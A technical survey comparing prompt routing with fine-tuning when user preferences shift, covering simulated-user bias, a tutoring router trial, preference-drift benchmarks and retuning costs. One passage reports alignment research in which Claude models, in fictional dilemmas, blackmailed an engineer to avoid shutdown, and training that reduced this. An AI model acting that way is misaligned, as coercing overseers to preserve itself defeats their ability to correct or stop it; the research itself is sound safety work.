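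Language models that simulate users tend to be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than people, more alike in style and less easily frustrated, and they gave more positive feedback. As a result, assistants succeeded more often with them than with real users. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, and took a first step towards closing it by combining simulators with complementary behavior.

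A router will probably recover from a shift faster with simulated users than with real ones, because simulated users are more uniform and give less noisy feedback. The operator can partly allow for this by adding noise, leaving most answers unrated, and checking whether the better of two routers still does better under several different simulators. The simulated choices also shouldn't follow the formula that the router assumes, unlike those in the experiments with APOHF.

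### A limited live trial

For the live trial, the operator assigns a small random share of users to the router and leaves the rest with the default prompt. Assigning by user rather than by conversation keeps anyone from using both systems. Before the trial, the operator should set its length, the main measure and the rate of harmful answers that would end it.

Small trials easily miss useful improvements. Suppose 20% of students go on to do exercises after a tutoring session and a router would raise this to 25%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial needs about 1,100 conversations with the router and 1,100 without it, and more if the same students return.

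Users can also compare routers directly. *RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) presents a platform where several routers each recommend a model for the same request. The user sees anonymous answers from the two most recommended models and can prefer one, call a tie or reject both. Each router that recommended one of the two gets that answer's score. The same procedure would work for prompts, but a router that often disagrees with the others rarely gets a score, even if it is right.

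### What to measure

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Reward before and after the shift | Average reward in each period |
| Time to recover | Requests until the recent average is within, say, 0.05 of the best prompt's new average |
| Dynamic regret | Reward lost against the best prompt at each moment |
| Worst group | Lowest average reward of any group |
| Harmful answers during exploration | Confirmed cases per 1,000 exploratory answers |

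Recovery after a shift in preferences is measured against the best prompt's new average, because the pool may no longer contain a prompt as good as the previous best. Dynamic regret can be calculated exactly only in a simulation, where the operator knows what every prompt would have scored. Even if none of 300 exploratory answers is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could be about 1%.

Ozolcer and Bae's health coach shows why results for the worst-served group should be reported separately. The model's weights stayed fixed while a policy decided when to use tools, such as running code on the user's sleep data. In the replay, always using a tool had the highest overall value, 0.304 compared with 0.044 for never using one. But among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, estimated satisfaction was 1.4 standard deviations lower with constant tool use.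 The study had only seven users, divided into four types, so the estimate for this type may be based on one or two people. The study therefore supports reporting groups separately more strongly than it supports any particular rule about tools.

### Controls that use only prompts

A router's score means little without the scores of simpler systems using the same model and prompt pool. Always using the default prompt shows what users would get without the router. Choosing prompts at random shows how much of the result comes from having a decent pool. The best single prompt in hindsight shows whether routing was necessary. The operator finds it by running every prompt through the whole simulation.

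Suppose a test has 1,000 requests before a shift and 1,000 after it. Prompt A, the default, averages 0.60 before the shift and 0.55 after. Prompt B falls from 0.75 to 0.45, and prompt C rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The router mostly uses B before the shift, then takes 200 requests to move to C.

| System | Before | After | Total reward | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1,420 | 80 |
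| Same router, learning switched off at the shift | 0.73 | 0.45 | 1,180 | 320 |
| Default prompt (A) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1,150 | 350 |
| Best single prompt in hindsight (C) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1,250 | 250 |
| Random choice | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1,200 | 300 |

Here the router beats every control, and the second row shows that it does so by adapting. The first two rows would have looked the same if the router had been tested only before the shift. In a live trial, the best of 20 prompts will look better than it is, because it ranks first partly by luck. Its average should therefore be measured on data that wasn't used to choose it.

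A bandit that ignores the features is another useful control. On one multiple-choice benchmark, Cho and colleagues got 88.8% with LinUCB and 88.7% with a version of Thompson sampling that did not use the question as input. The unaided model scored about eight points lower than LinUCB, so comparing only those two would have suggested that the features mattered.

The control should also use the language model the same way. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a live deployment in which a bandit chose the type of message and a language model wrote it. People accepted these messages more often than fixed templates chosen by a bandit alone. But there was no significant difference between this system and a language model that chose the type itself, so the gain over templates probably came from the writing.

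### The tutoring trial by Chang and colleagues

Chang and colleagues tested their Dutch tutoring router in simulation and then with real students. The router used the school subject and topic to choose among 20 teaching prompts that education experts had checked. To compute the reward, GPT-5-mini read each conversation and answered 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student corrected mistakes and whether the tutor gave help in gradual steps. The reward is a weighted sum of these answers, rescaled with a logistic function. The weights come from correlations between the answers and experts' ratings of 138 conversations. Justifying mistakes has the largest weight, 0.436, while showing curiosity has a weight of −0.161, so a student who asks a question beyond the task lowers the reward.

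Language models simulated motivated, mediocre and unmotivated students, using profiles drawn from real transcripts. After 16,000 training steps, the router averaged 0.694 over 390 simulated scenarios. Two fixed prompts, one from the company's live service and one from earlier research, scored 0.647 and 0.640, though an appendix lists 0.640 as the score for the company's prompt. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

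It is less clear that routing produced this gain. The trained router chose the same prompt, a structured style called "Analytical_opt", in 10 of 13 subjects, where that prompt averaged about 0.70. Using that prompt for everyone might have done nearly as well, but Chang and colleagues didn't report that control. At the start of training, when its choices were close to random, the router averaged 0.646, about the same as the fixed prompts.

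In the live trial, which ran in March and April 2026, Chang and colleagues randomly assigned students to the company's prompt or to a router trained for 2,000 steps in simulation and updated daily with new conversations. They analyzed 656 conversations with 359 students. The router scored 0.565 and the company's prompt 0.569 (p = 0.635). In the final week the router scored higher, 0.612 to 0.596, but with only 86 conversations the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.461).

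They also recorded how often a session led to formal exercises on the same day:

| System | Sessions leading to exercises |
|---|---|
| Company's prompt | 19.6% |
| Router, using its favorite prompt | 19.1% |
| Router, exploring | 28.1% |
| Router, both modes together | 20.8% |

The overall difference between the router and the company's prompt was not significant (p = 0.76), and the 28.1% rate is also weak evidence. The combined rate implies that about a fifth of the router's conversations, probably 50 to 60, were exploratory, so about five extra sessions would account for the higher rate. Students in this group also had the lowest accuracy on the exercises, 64.3% compared with 71.4% for the company's prompt, but this difference was not significant either.

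If the 28.1% reflects a real effect, it doesn't favor the router's learned choices. The paper lists the router's confidence in its preferred prompts as 7% to 9%, while choosing evenly among 20 prompts would give each one 5%. If these figures are the policy's probabilities, exploring was close to choosing at random.

The only significant result in the router's favor was that, among 381 conversations with at least five turns, its conversations were about three turns shorter (p = 0.007). Chang and colleagues interpret this as more efficient teaching. Across all conversations, the difference in length was not significant (p = 0.63). A prompt can affect whether a conversation reaches five turns, so a comparison limited to the longer conversations is no longer properly randomized. A shorter conversation may also mean that the student gave up. Treating brevity as success is also hard to reconcile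 with the score, which gives credit when a student sends at least four substantive messages.

### From Feynman to Coach

Training in simulation had led the live router to favor the "Feynman" prompt, which has students explain the topic to the tutor. After feedback from real students, the router switched to "Coach", which has the tutor give praise and step-by-step help. Coach averaged 0.622 over 45 live conversations and Feynman 0.558 over 164 (p = 0.025). The company's prompt averaged 0.568, and Coach's lead over it was not quite significant (p = 0.068).

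A plausible explanation is that simulated students are more willing to explain things than real teenagers are. Timing may also account for some of the difference. The router began to favor Coach only after some weeks of live feedback, and the company's prompt also scored higher in the last week (0.596) than over the whole trial (0.569).

The switch is good evidence that a few hundred real conversations can overturn what a router learned from simulated ones. But the switch corrected for a poor simulation, and nothing in the trial indicates that students' preferences or social norms changed. Chang and colleagues also compared the router only with fixed prompts, not with a fine-tuned model.

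### HorizonBench: when one person's preferences change

The tutoring trial had no recorded changes in preferences, but a benchmark can include them. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users, about 4,300 turns per user. Life events change some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. For example, a woman who enjoyed Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct answers. A model reads the history and picks the response that best suits the user from five options. When a preference has changed, one of the options fits the old preference.

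The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of the 4,245 questions right. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing. Scores this low were possible because the researchers had kept only questions that language models got wrong in all of five separate test runs without the history. When models erred on changed preferences, they chose the outdated option 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if their errors had been evenly spread. They were also 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both effects are consistent across models but small, so most of the errors have some other cause.

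A follow-up with two newer models gives clearer evidence that the difficulty is inferring a preference change the user hasn't stated. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% with the full history and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. Adding to those conversations one sentence in which the user states the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively. Searching the history for relevant passages made older models worse, because a conversation about a new job, for example, doesn't mention the preference it changes. Some questions may also be ambiguous. In a check of 60 items, a majority of three human annotators picked the intended new preference 86.7% of the time.

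To make the changes realistic, the researchers surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks, before and after events they had planned. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may come from people using the scale inconsistently, but the figures are a better basis for a planned shift than a guess.

In *HorizonBench*, models pick from finished responses. Nobody chooses a system prompt, and there is no feedback for a router to learn from, so the benchmark doesn't test prompt selection. Its results still suggest that a router shouldn't rely on a model to infer new preferences from old conversations, and that asking the user a short question may help more than a longer history. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a test with several successive preference changes, but it evaluates how agents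 store memories, not how they choose prompts.

### ProgressGym: when a society's values change

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, approached the problem on the scale of centuries. They trained versions of Llama 3 on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for people of the time. A questionnaire turns each model's values into 19 numbers, so that the benchmark can measure how close an assistant's values are to those of a period. It has three tasks:

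- PG-Follow gives the assistant new preference data each century and measures how well it keeps up.
- PG-Predict rewards it for being close to the values of later centuries.
- PG-Coevolve also trains the simulated people on the assistant's answers, then checks whether their values still develop as they did in history.

The simplest method retrained the assistant on each century's preferences. Another extended past trends to predict preferences and trained the assistant on those predictions. With DPO, plain retraining was slightly better at both following and predicting, and scored 7.03 out of nine for following. With RLHF, extending the trend raised the best score for following from 4.28 to 6.75. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. The stand-ins reflected historical trends only to a limited extent, and almost all the texts were in English.

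Every method in *ProgressGym* changes the assistant's weights, so the results don't show whether a prompt pool could keep up with shifting preferences. An operator could reuse the historical models as simulated users for a frozen assistant with a router, although the models are a century apart, which is far longer than any router would be in use.

Later work uses surveys of real people and shorter periods. *ChronoCulture* (2026) draws on two international survey programs covering 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. The six language models it tested could often predict a country's attitudes at one date but did not reliably capture how those attitudes changed. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about national cultures and notes that changes in values can reverse. Neither work tests a router or a choice of prompts. But if models are poor at tracking social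 change, an operator shouldn't let one decide alone which prompt fits current norms. The dated survey answers could also make the planned shift in a simulation more realistic, with each new survey round changing what the simulated users prefer.

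## Comparing prompt selection with fine-tuning

An operator who can change a model's weights could skip the router and train the model on the same feedback. Fine-tuning can make the model write answers that no prompt in the pool would produce, so its performance isn't limited by the quality of those prompts. But a tuned model stops learning when its training ends, while a router learns from each new reaction. Which method does better depends on how much tuning improves answers while preferences are stable, how often preferences change, and how quickly the operator can retune.

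### Align-Pro: prompting and RLHF in one framework

Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, compare a frozen model with a prompter in front of it to the same model tuned by RLHF. The prompter is a smaller, trainable language model that rewrites each request $x$ into a new prompt $x'$. If it writes $x'$ with probability $\rho(x'\mid x)$ and the frozen model is $\pi_F$, the user receives answer $y$ with probability

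$$\tilde\pi_\rho(y\mid x) = \sum_{x'} \pi_F(y\mid x')\,\rho(x'\mid x)$$

A router is the special case in which $x'$ is always the user's request preceded by one of the pool's system prompts. The formula averages over prompts, so no router can make an answer more likely than the most favorable prompt in the pool does.

RLHF changes the probabilities of the answers themselves:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_F(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

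Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With $\beta = 0.25$, if one answer scores 0.5 higher than another, tuning multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 7.4. Tuning can therefore make a rare answer common, but a router can do so only if some prompt already makes that answer common.

The prompter also has a penalty. Training maximizes the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the prompter's divergence from a starting prompter $\rho_0$. (The divergence here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart.) The best prompter is then

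$$\rho^*(x'\mid x) = \frac{\rho_0(x'\mid x)\, e^{R(x,x')/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

$R(x,x')$ is the average reward of the frozen model's answers to $x'$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a pool has three prompts that are equally likely at the start, and $\lambda$ is 0.1:

| Prompt | Average reward | Starting probability | $e^{R/\lambda}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.33 | 148 | 0.04 |
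| B | 0.6 | 0.33 | 403 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.33 | 2,981 | 0.84 |

The mean reward rises from 0.63 to 0.76. Always using C would give 0.80, so the penalty lowers the mean by about 0.04. The formula assumes that the rewards are known, but a router has to learn them.

### Can enough divergence close the gap?

The main theorem limits how far the best prompter can fall behind RLHF. Let $J$ be a system's average reward, $r_{\max}$ the highest possible reward, and $d_{TV}$ the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Then

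$$J(\pi^*) - J(\tilde\pi_{\rho^*}) \le \underbrace{r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_{TV}(\pi^*(\cdot\mid x),\, \pi_F(\cdot\mid x))\big]}_{\text{effect of tuning}} + \underbrace{r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_{TV}(\pi_F(\cdot\mid x),\, \pi_F(\cdot\mid x'))\big]}_{\text{effect of the starting prompts}} - \underbrace{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\rho^* \Vert \rho_0)\big]}_{\text{credit for a better prompter}}$$

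The proof moves from the tuned model to the prompted one in three steps:

1. It replaces the tuned model with the frozen one. This can cost at most $r_{\max}$ times the distance between their answers.
2. It puts the starting prompter in front of the frozen model, which has a cost of the same form.
3. It replaces the starting prompter with the best one. Because the best prompter does at least as well after paying its penalty, its reward must be higher by at least the size of that penalty.

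Trivedi and colleagues conclude that the prompter needs only a limited "budget" of divergence to perform about as well as RLHF. If the highest reward is 1 and the two distances are $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, the right-hand side reaches zero when the divergence is $(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)/\lambda$. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can choose the divergence freely, because $\lambda$, the starting probabilities and the rewards determine it. Suppose the two distances add up to 0.5 in the example with three prompts:

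| $\lambda$ | Mean reward | Divergence | Divergence needed | Credit in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 50 | 0.01 |

The divergence stays far below the amount needed. With $n$ equally likely prompts, it can't exceed $\ln n$, which is 1.10 for three prompts and 3.0 for twenty. The credit is therefore at most $\lambda \ln n$, which vanishes as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The bound gets weaker as the prompter gets better, because in that same limit the prompter always uses the best prompt and its reward is highest.

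So the theorem doesn't show whether prompting can match RLHF. A prompter can even get a higher reward than the tuned model, because RLHF's penalty keeps that model from reaching the highest possible reward. The bound is also a poor guide to building a pool of prompts. To serve people with different tastes, a pool needs prompts that change the answers a lot, but such prompts loosen the bound by increasing the effect of the starting prompts.

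### Align-Pro's experiments

The experiments used two small models, Phi-3.5-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as prompters to rewrite requests for two frozen models, which the results list as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The system wrote new prompts rather than selecting them from a pool, and the preferences never changed.

Trivedi and colleagues compare prompt selection with RLHF by mean reward, as scored by a reward model. They report that the prompted model scored higher than the untuned model on all three datasets and came close to the RLHF-tuned model. They give no figures in the text for the remaining difference.

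The win rates don't involve RLHF at all. GPT-4 compared answers from the prompted model with answers from the untuned model on 100 samples per setting:

| Prompter and frozen model | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Orca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi with Llama | 60–24 | 46–37 | 63–26 |
| Qwen 1.5B with Llama | 65–23 | 67–23 | 63–30 |
| Phi with Qwen 7B | 59–27 | 58–27 | 46–46 |
| Qwen 1.5B with Qwen 7B | 56–30 | 59–25 | 59–27 |

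The prompted model won 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied the other, though a result of 46 to 37 could easily be due to chance. The untuned model may also have been given the wrong instruction. In one of the three published examples, it begins its answer to a question about heart surgery by offering a refined version of the text for another language model to use, which reads like a reply to the instruction meant for the prompter. If the untuned model received that instruction throughout, the comparison was unfair.

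The prompter's rewards also varied least, which the paper attributes to the frozen model giving more uniform answers. That makes the system more reliable, but uniform answers are a disadvantage when users want different things.

### BPO against PPO and DPO

In an earlier study, *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared prompting with tuning directly. Their method, BPO, also rewrites users' requests. They took about 14,000 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and had ChatGPT compare the answers and rewrite each request to elicit answers like the preferred one. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to do the rewriting.

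They tested BPO on two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model of the time, against versions tuned with PPO-based RLHF and with DPO. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, averaged over four sets of test questions:

| Comparison | 7B, GPT-4 as judge | 13B, GPT-4 as judge | 7B, Claude as judge | 13B, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPO over PPO | 13.8 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
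| BPO over DPO | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| BPO with DPO over DPO alone | 12.8 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 14.0 |

BPO clearly beat PPO and roughly tied with DPO. For the smaller model, the average difference between BPO and DPO was only 0.2 points, but results varied widely by test set. BPO led by 11.3 points on 80 varied questions written to test Vicuna and trailed by 11.5 points on 252 tasks written by experts.

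The comparison wasn't quite even. BPO used ChatGPT to analyze the preference data, so it benefited from a stronger model than the tuned models had access to. PPO ran for a single pass with recommended settings, and more tuning might have improved its results. The judge's instructions also listed depth and level of detail among the criteria, which may have favored BPO because it often adds requests for explanations and more detail to prompts.

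Prompting and tuning worked well together, which is the most useful result for today. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 7B model beat the original by 18.5 points with BPO, 20.4 with DPO, and 29.1 with both. The gains seem to overlap, since the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the two, but adding either method to the other still helped. The models are now very old, and BPO, like Align-Pro's prompter, targeted fixed preferences.

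### Newer evidence from neighboring tasks

*GEPA* (2025) compares prompt writing with reinforcement learning on tasks with a measurable score. A language model reads records of earlier attempts, describes what went wrong, and proposes and tests new prompts. The method keeps prompts with different strengths and combines the lessons from them. GEPA reached a higher final score than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method trained on 24,000 trial runs. It also beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimizer, by 12 percentage points on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

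GEPA's efficiency would be valuable after a shift, when feedback on the new preferences is scarce. However, it writes prompts for a task with a fixed goal, so the results don't show how well it would follow changing preferences from noisy feedback.

The two approaches can be compared in content moderation, where norms are expected to change. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, a traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of labeled examples and usually has to be retrained for a new policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that instead label content according to a written policy supplied with each request, so the operator can change the rules by editing the text.

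The trade magazine TechInformed reports that both gpt-oss-safeguard models beat the much larger gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's internal test of accuracy across several policies. Large classifiers trained on labeled data could still do better on some complex risks, and the safeguard models need more time and computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the safeguard models when a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier, as is the case just after a norm changes.

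OpenAI made the safeguard models by fine-tuning its gpt-oss models to reason from policies, so they don't clearly show that prompting is better than fine-tuning. They are better evidence for combining the two, with training to make a model follow written rules well and prompts to supply the current rules. The models label content rather than write answers for users, and their setup doesn't include selecting among prompts.

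### Fine-tuning that also adapts

A model fine-tuned once and never updated is too weak a baseline for evaluating a prompt router, because any competent operator would retrain it at some point. Several methods also make retraining more responsive to changes in preferences.

The drift-aware form of DPO by Son and colleagues, called NS-DPO, multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight that depends on its age. If $h_i$ is the difference in implied score between the preferred and the rejected answer in comparison $i$, made at time $t_i$, training for time $T$ minimizes

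$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma(h_i)$$

This is the same idea as discounting in a bandit, and the theory even recommends the same formula for the forgetting factor $\gamma$.

One test used data from 100 time steps. One reward model labeled the comparisons up to a certain step, and a different one labeled the rest. When the change came at step 81, only the last 20 steps reflected the new preferences. Those steps carry 20% of the total weight if all steps are weighted equally, but about 65% with $\gamma = 0.95$.

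The researchers measured how often the tuned Llama 2 model ranked the currently preferred answer higher. NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by up to 20 percentage points when preferences had changed recently and most labels had flipped, and it matched DPO when preferences had not changed. In another test, preferences shifted gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO stayed above 60%, while the methods that ignored time scored around 55%. Adding the date to each prompt and training as usual hardly helped.

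These shifts are simulated, and a model that correctly ranks two given answers may not write good ones. NS-DPO also needs data from after the shift. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and equal numbers of comparisons per step, the new preferences outweigh the old ones only after about 14 steps, or about 1,400 new comparisons at the test's rate of 100 per step.

SPRInG uses records of real people over time. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, gave each user an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of an unchanged base model. They divided the histories of 100 researchers and 100 Amazon reviewers into five periods and updated the adapters after each one:

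1. For each new text by the user, the system compares how well the model predicts it with and without the adapter. A text scores high if the adapter doesn't help with it yet and the base model finds it reasonably fluent.
2. The system trains the adapter on the top 30% of texts.
3. It stores up to 50 texts that the updated adapter still predicts poorly.
4. When the user makes a request, it looks for relevant stored texts and averages the model's predictions with and without them.

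The measure was ROUGE-1, the word overlap between the model's text and what the user actually wrote. SPRInG scored 0.350 on abstracts, compared with 0.337 for the best competing method, and 0.326 on reviews, compared with 0.312. Ordinary retrieval, which adds past texts to the prompt of a model without an adapter, scored at most 0.301 on abstracts and did worse on reviews than using no history.

Choosing what to train on seems to matter less than the paper suggests. On abstracts, without retrieval, the adapter scored 0.324 when trained on selected texts and 0.300 when trained on all texts. A rival method that retrained on the entire accumulated history also scored 0.300, while another that trained on everything from the latest period only scored 0.319, so much of the gain may come from leaving out old data. Adding retrieval raised the adapter's score from 0.324 to 0.351, so retrieval helped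 at least as much as selecting the training texts. A person's texts can also change because of a new research topic or purchase, so better scores don't always mean that the system adapted to a change in taste.

*COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) updates the model after every round of interaction. It gives each of 256 simulated users a personal embedding, a short series of learned vectors placed before the user's request. When a user leaves feedback, training adjusts the embedding, the model's predictions of that user's ratings, and its answers. When there is no feedback, training uses the model's predicted rating instead. In tests, these predictions ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the simulated user 73% of the time.

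When users left feedback half the time, the scores out of 10 on new tasks were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.36 |
| Written profile of the user in the prompt, no training | 3.65 |
| Written profile, with training | 4.47 |
| COPE | 4.69 |
| COPE with retrieval of past interactions | 5.23 |

Training the model with a written profile raised the score by 0.82, while replacing the profile with an embedding added only 0.22. However, the score multiplies a rating for personalization by a rating for task completion, and the training rewarded both. The model also had only 1.7 billion parameters, so training may have helped it complete tasks that a larger model could complete without it.

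Cao and colleagues also changed the simulated users' preferences partway through. COPE's scores stayed high or recovered quickly when preferences changed within familiar subjects. They dropped immediately when users moved to entirely new subjects, then recovered. This study's setup is the closest of the three to a live router's, and its results suggest that a tuned model can learn continuously from sparse feedback. Neither COPE nor SPRInG was compared with a router that selects system prompts.

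### Which alignment training generalizes

How well a fine-tuned model competes with prompt selection also depends on its training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied ways to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. One approach was to train on situations that closely resembled the test, and another was to train on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice.

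According to a summary on the blog ice-ice-bear (2026), training on 3 million tokens (pieces of words) of advice improved the test result as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like situations. Training on advice also led to better results on a separate assessment of the model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on test-like situations, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in scenarios unlike its training data. An extract from the study on the link blog skybrian-links reports that training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about a well-behaved AI cut misbehavior to less than a third, although neither resembled the test.

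The effect of alignment training also depends on the training before it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. Models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values.

These studies concern safety and general values, and the preferences in them didn't drift, but they still affect the comparison between fine-tuning and a router in two ways. Testing a tuned model only on requests like its training data could make it look better than it is. And if an operator trains only on examples of the new preference, without explaining the reasons for it, a poor result may be due more to the data than to fine-tuning.

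### A fair comparison

A fair test needs several tuned models, because each answers a different question:

| System | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| Frozen model with a router | The system under test |
| Model tuned once, before the shift | How much tuning helps while preferences are stable |
| Model retuned on a schedule, all data weighted equally | What ordinary maintenance achieves |
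| Model retuned on the same schedule with time weights | How much forgetting old data helps |
| Retuned model with a router on top | Whether the router helps between retunings |

The prompt-only controls for a router belong in the test as well. The systems should then share the following conditions:

1. **The same starting model.** If the tuned system starts from a better model, its lead may have nothing to do with tuning.
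2. **The same feedback.** Each system gets the same number of reactions and can use only those that would have arrived by that point. Choices between two answers are a good format, since both DPO and a dueling bandit can learn from them.
3. **The same shifts.** Preferences change at the same request for every system, with no signal. The operator chooses the forgetting rates and the retraining schedule beforehand, using different simulated shifts.
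4. **The same judge.** The judge doesn't know which system wrote an answer, and it applies the preferences that hold at that moment. It should also be independent of any model that supplied rewards during training, because a system can learn to please a particular judge. Ideally, people check a sample of its decisions.
5. **The same budget.** The router's costs include writing and testing the pool. The costs of tuning include failed runs, safety tests and the computing power to serve a custom model.

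The budget should also cover the effort put into each system. If the operator spends two weeks improving prompts and then fine-tunes with default settings, the result will favor prompts.

The operator has to recheck each retuned model's general abilities and its response to harmful requests. COPE largely kept its general abilities after 51 rounds of updates, but other methods or longer runs may not. If a router selects the prompts, the operator also has to retest them and give less weight to the router's old estimates, as after any change of model.

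### How quickly retuning has to happen

The timing of retuning can decide which method earns the higher average reward. Consider a hypothetical test of 10,000 requests in which preferences change after the first 5,000. The fine-tuned model averages a reward of 0.80 before the shift and 0.55 after it, until the operator retunes it and restores the average to 0.80. The router averages 0.72 before the shift, 0.55 for the next 500 requests, and 0.70 after that, because the best prompt in its pool suits the new preferences slightly less well.

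The router's total reward is

$$5{,}000 \times 0.72 + 500 \times 0.55 + 4{,}500 \times 0.70 = 7{,}025$$

If retuning takes effect $k$ requests after the shift, the tuned model's total is

$$5{,}000 \times 0.80 + 0.55\,k + 0.80\,(5{,}000 - k) = 8{,}000 - 0.25\,k$$

The tuned model wins if $k$ is below 3,900.

| System | Before the shift | After the shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned once | 4,000 | 2,750 | 6,750 |
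| Retuned after 4,000 requests | 4,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Router | 3,600 | 3,425 | 7,025 |
| Retuned after 1,000 requests | 4,000 | 3,750 | 7,750 |

A study that included only the model tuned once would conclude that the router is better. With prompt retuning, the ranking reverses.

The tuned model can tolerate such a long delay partly because it built a 400-point lead before the shift. If the test counted only requests after the shift, retuning would have to take effect within 2,300 requests. Results therefore favor the router if they cover only the period after a shift, and the tuned model if they include a long stable period before it. The operator should choose a test length that matches how often preferences change in practice.

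More frequent shifts also shorten the deadline for retuning. If preferences change every 1,000 requests, with the same drop each time, and the router again needs 500 requests to recover, it earns 625 per cycle. To match that, retuning has to take effect within 700 requests of each shift.

How much time these deadlines allow depends on traffic. At 100 requests a day, 3,900 requests take 39 days, which is probably enough time to collect data, train a model and test it. At 10,000 a day, they take a little over nine hours. Heavy traffic provides more feedback but does little to speed up safety tests or human approval, so it tends to favor a router whose prompts have already passed review.

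Feedback can be the tighter limit. If one request in ten produces a comparison, the operator has only 390 new comparisons after 3,900 requests, far fewer than the roughly 1,400 needed for new preferences to outweigh old ones in the NS-DPO example. The operator could discount old data more steeply or pay raters for more comparisons, though raters' tastes may differ from users'. The router's 500 requests would produce just 50 comparisons, which might be enough to choose between two very different prompts but hardly enough to choose among 20.

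The operator can also use both methods. Suppose the router is added to the tuned model, the reward is 0.80 before the shift, and the router again needs 500 requests to raise it from 0.55 to 0.70. If retuning restores 0.80 after 4,000 requests, the total reward is 7,525, about 500 more than with either the router or equally slow retuning alone. This assumes that the prompts work as well on the tuned model as on the original. BPO's results with DPO make that plausible for fixed preferences, but training a model heavily on one style could make it less responsive to prompts for another. The operator can check this before any shift by measuring how much each prompt changes both models' answers.
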